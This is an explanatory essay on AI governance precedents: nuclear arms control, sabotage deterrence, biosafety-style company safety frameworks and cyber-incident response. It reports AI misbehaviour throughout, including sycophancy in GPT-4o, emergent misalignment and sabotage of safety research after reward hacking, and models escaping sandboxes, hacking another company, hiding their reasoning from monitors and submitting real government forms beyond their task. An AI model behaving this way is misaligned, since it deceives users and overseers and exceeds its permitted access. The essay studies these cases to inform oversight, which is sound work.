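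Arms control treaties have also relied on physical measurements that both sides accepted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz call nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for military AI because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify. That record is a strong reason to copy the diplomacy, but it depended on such measurements, and AI researchers do not yet have a comparable way to show whether a model will do harm. The record has also become less encouraging because New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

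Other critics cited in Hatz's review point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Many of the reviewed authors therefore prefer to combine features of several institutions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A second design does not need an agency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, as a parallel to *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

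Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it could dominate the others if it kept control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and they could do so by sabotage. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

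Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. Spies first learn what a rival is building. Insiders or hackers then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that is not enough, the attacker can openly disable power or cooling systems, bomb the data centres, or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because nobody can reliably defend a large data centre. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

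They also recommend ways to keep the standoff stable, most of which have Cold War precedents. States should make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that rivals do not sabotage ordinary AI services. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable.

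Inspection is important because MAIM has to stop a research project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else once it has happened. Suppose a state watches 100 large AI projects in a rival country, of which two are dangerous. Its analysts recognise a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless one 10% of the time. On average they will flag 1.8 dangerous projects and 9.8 harmless ones, so more than four in five of the projects they flag will be harmless. Acting on these suspicions could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

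Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage partly because training often goes wrong by itself, which makes an attack hard to detect. But a developer who blames a software bug will not learn that building superintelligence leads to sabotage, so a covert attack can delay one project without deterring the next. They partly address this by asking states to publicize their readiness to attack.

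*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues give developers a reason to improve their security, because they also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals. Developers can do this and remain vulnerable to sabotage by rival states only if their security is good enough to stop criminals but not a rival's intelligence service. That is possible, since states have far greater resources, but the range of suitable security levels is narrow.

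### Four assumptions tested in 2026

Both designs rest on assumptions that were mostly true of nuclear weapons. The table compares them with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Assumption | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| There is a scarce material that inspectors can count | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips are scarce, but anyone can copy a released model |
| The important facilities are visible | Reactors, enrichment plants and missile silos are hard to hide completely | Satellites can see large data centres but not what they compute; a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train |
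| Only a few states matter | Ten have built the weapons | The United States and China lead, but private companies build the models and people everywhere use them |
| Everyone would recognise a hostile act | A test, launch or explosion | A dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one |

The first assumption is the weakest because of *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run and modify them. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the news site Axios that many Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, had no safeguards, and could be imported anywhere in the world (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

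The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. If open-weight models are six months behind (an illustrative figure), then even an agency that perfectly guarded the leading laboratories could keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for only about six months. Software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses that the new models had found. But afterwards more inspectors would not help, because the model would be on computers all over the world. Scarcity is therefore a critical assumption for the agency, and if it fails, a different response is needed, such as better defences. In the interview that Brown reports, Bessent also said that the United States should worry more about "resilience and defense".

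Open-weight models weaken the case for MAIM less, because it concerns only the projects closest to superintelligence. Those projects still need enormous data centres, which few organisations can afford. The last assumption in the table matters most for deterrence, since a state that cannot recognise a dangerous project does not know when to carry out its threat.

Both designs also focus on who possesses powerful AI, so they would do little about sycophancy or emergent misalignment in models that companies sell legally. An international agency could write standards for these failures, but counting chips would not reveal them.

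### Horowitz and Kahn's objection

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear framework in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear material for energy and withhold it from countries that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere.

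Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips can play this role. One company in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch firm, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China. Export controls also encourage other countries to make their own. They conclude that controls can buy time but cannot prevent the technology from spreading. If open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less need for restricted chips.

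Another of their objections is that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is as a weapon. The last is that even one old atomic bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather build on bodies that already set rules for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

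Supporters of nuclear precedents can answer that buying time is a worthwhile aim. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which is easier than keeping them from China. Leaky chip controls may still stop a group that needs thousands of chips and has no factory to make them. Fujimoto and Benz avoid the objection about generality by discussing only military AI. Historians add that the nuclear order looks tidier now than it did to its founders. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the founders were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers are about AI today.

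The reply that AI's value comes gradually depends on a forecast. Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but in June 2025 they called it an ambiguous and unproven concept. They also suggested that adding computing power might stop producing rapid gains. The rapid growth of AI's time horizons since then has weakened that part of their case, while strong open-weight models have supported their argument that it is hard to keep abilities from spreading. Faster progress at the frontier makes Hendrycks and colleagues' worry more serious, but having competitors close behind also makes the nuclear cartel harder to copy.

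### How the precedent changes the policy

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology with three other precedents (the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) on four traits. In the table, the first four columns of answers are Vermeer's, and the last two apply the same questions to AI in late 2026.

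| Trait | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering (1970s) | Leading AI models | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers for competitors | Yes | Falling | No | No | Yes | Low for anyone adapting a released model |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, chips and data centres | Few after release |

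Each precedent leads to a different policy. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets, Vermeer thinks an international agency could work. It would have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own AI industry. If the risks are small, governments could leave most rules to engineers and companies, as they did with the internet, and spend public money on useful research that businesses neglect.

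The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. Vermeer warns governments to consider the history of encryption before restricting such AI by law. The United States tried to control exports of encryption products, but the software spread anyway. The controls also hurt American companies and raised questions about free speech.

Genetic engineering is an alternative model. In the early 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the research could continue. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community that agreed on a few technical risks. Later efforts to govern the editing of human embryos involved more people and harder ethical questions, and in 2018 a scientist in China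 announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of the country's rules. AI today looks more like the later case. A public call in 2023 to pause the training of the largest models had little effect, even on many who had signed it.

Vermeer's traits make the choice of precedent easier to examine, but the answers can change quickly. A new ability may first appear in a model that only a few companies can afford to train, where nuclear-style controls are plausible. Some months later, an open-weight model may have the same ability, and the government will then need the policy for AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain. Planners had far longer to adjust to nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. The main treaty against their spread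 came in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In practice, governments have borrowed a more modest part of the nuclear system. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that controls on chip exports were not part of the talks. The United States has restricted these exports for years without China's agreement.

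Later that week, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone".

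The original hotline was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel has a similar purpose but does not define the incidents it covers. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

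A definition would be hard to write. According to Brown, Bessent told Axios that the talks had covered AI agents that escape control and cyber or biological attacks by non-state groups. Bessent also mentioned an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Neither government had attacked the other, and it is not obvious which should have raised the alarm.

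ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included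 that agreement.

A channel for governments to warn each other about incidents is sensible to borrow first, because it works without scarce materials or inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz recommend similar confidence-building measures while countries are still working out what they want from AI. But a government can warn another only about incidents it knows about. During the Cold War, each government owned its nuclear weapons and could expect its forces to report an accident. American AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies, and Brown reports that Bessent said government reviews of them are voluntary.

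## Biosafety levels as a model for AI company safety frameworks

Government reviews of American AI models are voluntary, so companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release. They set out their rules in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and modelled it loosely on the safety levels of biological laboratories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The frameworks have led to real safeguards against biological weapons and cyber attacks, but some actual AI failures have looked quite unlike a pathogen in a laboratory.

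### Four levels of containment

American laboratories follow a government manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which has sorted work with microbes into four biosafety levels since 1984. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. The table compares the biosafety levels with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), introduced in 2023.

| Level | Typical microbe | Main precautions in the laboratory | Anthropic's counterpart in 2023 |
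|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, work on an open bench | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that may release droplets | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more help than a search engine |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
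| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets | Not yet defined |

The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. In 2020 the CDC allowed laboratories to test patients' samples for the new coronavirus at level 2 but told them to grow the virus only at level 3. Staff assess the risk before they start, and the precautions protect them and their neighbours while the work goes on. Accidents still happen. After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus in laboratories, and the Beijing infections led to nine cases and one death.

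WHO moved away from the four levels in 2020, in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. Too many laboratories had simply matched each microbe to a level, and WHO wanted them to choose precautions based on the work they planned. Anthropic borrowed a scheme that some specialists were already loosening, and made a similar change itself in 2026.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

In 2023 Anthropic had to write rules for dangers that no existing model posed. It used "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026), each of which required stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to block requests for such help and better protect the model's weights against theft. Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the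 higher levels for later.

The original policy also had a safety margin. Anthropic tested its models whenever their *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger point, so a model that passed should have been safe beyond the next test. Nobody could predict that far ahead with confidence. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and it dropped the figure in October 2024.

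Until 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, a commitment still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits the company to meeting the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid", and now asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe. In exchange, it publishes a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a risk report.

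*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic's risk reports rely largely on its own account of itself. The company must have an outsider review a report only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if a trust that helps govern the company asks for a review. By contrast, American laboratories that do certain genetic research with federal money need a biosafety committee with at least two outside members.

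### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly uses "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the addition but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

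The approach has spread widely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies and finds that most describe dangerous capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

These frameworks rest on four assumptions: that developers know which kinds of ability are dangerous, that their tests will reveal a dangerous ability before release, that the danger lies in what a model can do, and that it begins when people outside the company can use the model. None of the companies held all four without exception, but together the assumptions determined where the companies focused most of their testing.

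A developer can apply its planned safeguards earlier if a model learns biology sooner than expected, but a stricter filter on questions about pathogens will not help people harmed by the way a model treats ordinary users. Laboratory precautions apply from the moment someone opens a vial, so the assumption about release did not come from laboratories.

### Safeguards that thresholds produced

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though it had not established that it could. The main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI models that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 attempts to get around a model's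 restrictions. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%.

Anthropic says its policy led it to develop these tools. A company has reasons to praise its own rules, and fear of bad publicity might have led to some of the same work. But the classifiers cost money on every request, and the policy did what a threshold is supposed to do by making them a condition of release.

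OpenAI's thresholds have also taken effect before a release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then required its strictest security for all work with Astra and used software to monitor every internal use of the model.

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Laboratories handle dangerous microbes in a similar way, and a virus that is off limits to most people may be available to trained staff in a suitable building. The biosafety template has served fairly well for dangers like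 these, which experts already understand and a few malicious users might exploit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of its GPT-4o model. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

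OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause of the sycophancy. Developers train such models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had limited sycophancy.

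An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.9 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training starts to favour flattery. The change happens at about 43%, and developers couldn't detect it from either score alone.

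Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious users might cause. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it out. None of the tests used in the launch decision measured sycophancy.

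OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but OpenAI had not put it on the list of things that could stop a release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, although a trial that measures what users like will tend to count flattery as an improvement.

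Ten days earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories in its framework, choosing instead to deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring for violations after release (Fortune, 2025). The old category would probably not have caught the update anyway, because it concerned models that talk people into something new, whereas GPT-4o mostly agreed with what they already thought.

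After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. These were a different kind of safeguard, since no higher level in the framework would have required them.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

The lawsuits that followed concern more than the withdrawn update. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts over several months. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so if his parents are right, withdrawing it did not remove the problem.

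The plaintiffs in seven more suits, filed in November 2025, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

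These are allegations, and cause will be hard to establish in any single case. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some may have found help there. But the suits describe a kind of harm that the companies did not design their thresholds to detect. The users were not trying to hurt anyone else, and the chatbot needed no rare scientific knowledge to do what the plaintiffs describe.

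### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Two months before the GPT-4o update, Jan Betley and colleagues found a failure that is even harder to fit into capability levels. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

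On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as suggesting that AI should enslave people or giving harmful advice. The original GPT-4o and a version trained on secure code never did so on these questions. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. AI safety researchers surveyed before publication found the result highly surprising, so probably no one would have listed it as a category of risk.

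Two further experiments help to explain it. In one, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. This model behaved normally, so the code alone did not cause the misbehaviour, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In the other, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That model misbehaved on unrelated questions only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

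*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives reason to think that ordinary training can cause wider misbehaviour, even if no company would train a model on sabotaged code. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had made cheating more likely than usual, and they also found that a small change in the training instructions removed most of the wider misbehaviour.

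Neither experiment gave a model a dangerous new ability, so a test of abilities would have missed the change. Such tests are still useful for estimating the most harm a badly behaved model could do. Anthropic accepts that an early argument for a model's safety may rely heavily on what the model cannot do. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and safety then depends more on how they behave.

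### Tests without a clear answer

Even for dangers on the list, tests have turned out to be less decisive than the companies expected. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model can help someone grow a pathogen. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but calls the results ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

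The threshold for AI research is no easier to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like.

Under the current definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic uses a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

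METR's October estimate of a doubling at Anthropic comes close to this definition, but its uncertainty range was wide enough that the company could have been above or below the threshold.

Laboratories face a milder version of this problem. A new virus may need a provisional level until researchers have studied it, but it will still be the same virus when they finish. When Anthropic has been unsure whether safeguards were required, it has applied them anyway. This is sensible as long as the safeguards are practical, but Anthropic expects that no company could meet the requirements at higher levels by itself.

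### Danger before release

Developers use their most powerful models for months before anyone else does. The models write code, run experiments and help to test their successors. A misaligned model in this position could influence how the company trains the next model, or distort the evidence about whether it is safe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, in its section on this threat, rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than harm from the company's own use.

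OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal tests that summer, the company's models broke out of their restricted environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring from the training and internal use it thought most risky to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools. This takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before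 continuing any such training run at the frontier.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

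The sources are anonymous, and their number is not evidence of how common these views are. But both companies had already taken the central worry seriously in public. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model also has a safety drawback, because outsiders have fewer chances to find its faults. OpenAI saw what was wrong with its GPT-4o update only after two days of public use, although its own tests had mostly looked good.

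Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and for outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Those two measures would apply to internal models, which a pause in releases does not by itself make safer.

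The frameworks always addressed this danger to some extent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, notes that OpenAI had already included misalignment during internal use, though it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. Anthropic must now publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones. Outsiders may therefore learn of such a model after it has been in use for weeks, whereas a laboratory has to meet the requirements for a virus before the virus arrives.

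### Were the frameworks only meant for catastrophes?

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes, above all the misuse of AI to make weapons, and that they should not be faulted for omitting other risks, just as a biosafety manual is not faulted for omitting falls from ladders. Anthropic states that its policy is only one part of its safety work and that it handles other risks elsewhere. OpenAI argued similarly when it dropped persuasion because, in its view, persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. A short list can also help a company focus, because one that treats every fault as a possible catastrophe may give none of them enough attention.

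This is a good answer to the claim that the biological thresholds should have caught a flattering chatbot, but a less convincing defence of how OpenAI decided on launches in April 2025. The company also examined models' behaviour in other ways, but those checks did not have the same power to stop a release. Leaving a danger out of the framework is reasonable only if someone else has the authority to act on it, and OpenAI gave its reviewers that authority only after the update had failed.

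OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a fault in ChatGPT had gravely injured one in every 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users (an illustrative rate), 5,000 people would have been hurt. That total would be as large as in a disaster the framework covers, but it would consist of separate injuries that no test for weapons could predict. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was not convinced by OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion, and argued that the need for a response from society did not excuse the company from making its own.

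OpenAI has since brought part of the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to OpenAI (2026), the document shows how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the older framework remains the foundation. Lawmakers may therefore have done more than the GPT-4o episode to widen the list.

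The defence fails completely for emergent misalignment and internal use. Both could contribute to a catastrophe without any malicious user, and all three companies now include misalignment among the severe risks they plan for. Their original levels offered little protection against it, because a stricter level mainly meant better filters on what customers could ask and better security for the weights. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, which is closer to the practice of biological laboratories than the first frameworks were.

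## Cyber-incident response as a model for AI emergencies

Safety frameworks are supposed to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. Governments also need a plan for when these frameworks fail, and American officials have mostly adapted theirs from how organisations respond to cyber attacks. This template fits an AI model that breaks into a computer system, but it works less well when a popular model turns out to have learned a harmful tendency, because there is no intruder to remove and there may be no quick repair.

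### What governments have planned

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations protect their computers, held two exercises in 2024 to prepare a playbook for AI, which it published in January 2025. According to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), AI companies can use the playbook to share information voluntarily with CISA through an existing partnership with industry. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told officials to add AI to CISA's existing playbooks for cyber incidents.

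By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST responded with ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) refers to AI as "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered the government in September to change the term (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

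The three agencies introduced the term *control incident* for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. An event can be both, as when an agent hacks another company.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised, so a team watching only for intrusions would have had little to find.

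California and the European Union have made some incident reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 covers deaths and injuries caused by the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

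China has added AI to its general emergency system. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI among the dangers it covers, and two months later Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using the tests and tiered safeguards from companies' safety frameworks in the prevention and warning phases. This would be quick to set up, but Chinese officials would also adopt the frameworks' assumption that developers already know which abilities to test for.

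| Plan | Existing institution or model | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook, January 2025 | CISA's partnership with industry | Sharing information about threats to AI systems | Voluntary |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CISA's playbooks and NIST's standards | Adding AI to cyber-incident procedures | Instructions to agencies |
| US key practices, October 2026 | NIST's guidance on cyber incidents | Limits on agents, monitoring, drills, shutdown policies | Voluntary |
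| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Law |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, 2025 | Product-safety law, with a new AI Office | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Law, with a voluntary code |
| China's national emergency plan, 2025 | The system for disasters, accidents and epidemics | Prevention, warning, response and recovery | Government policy |

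The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. It has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the reporting system. However, the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

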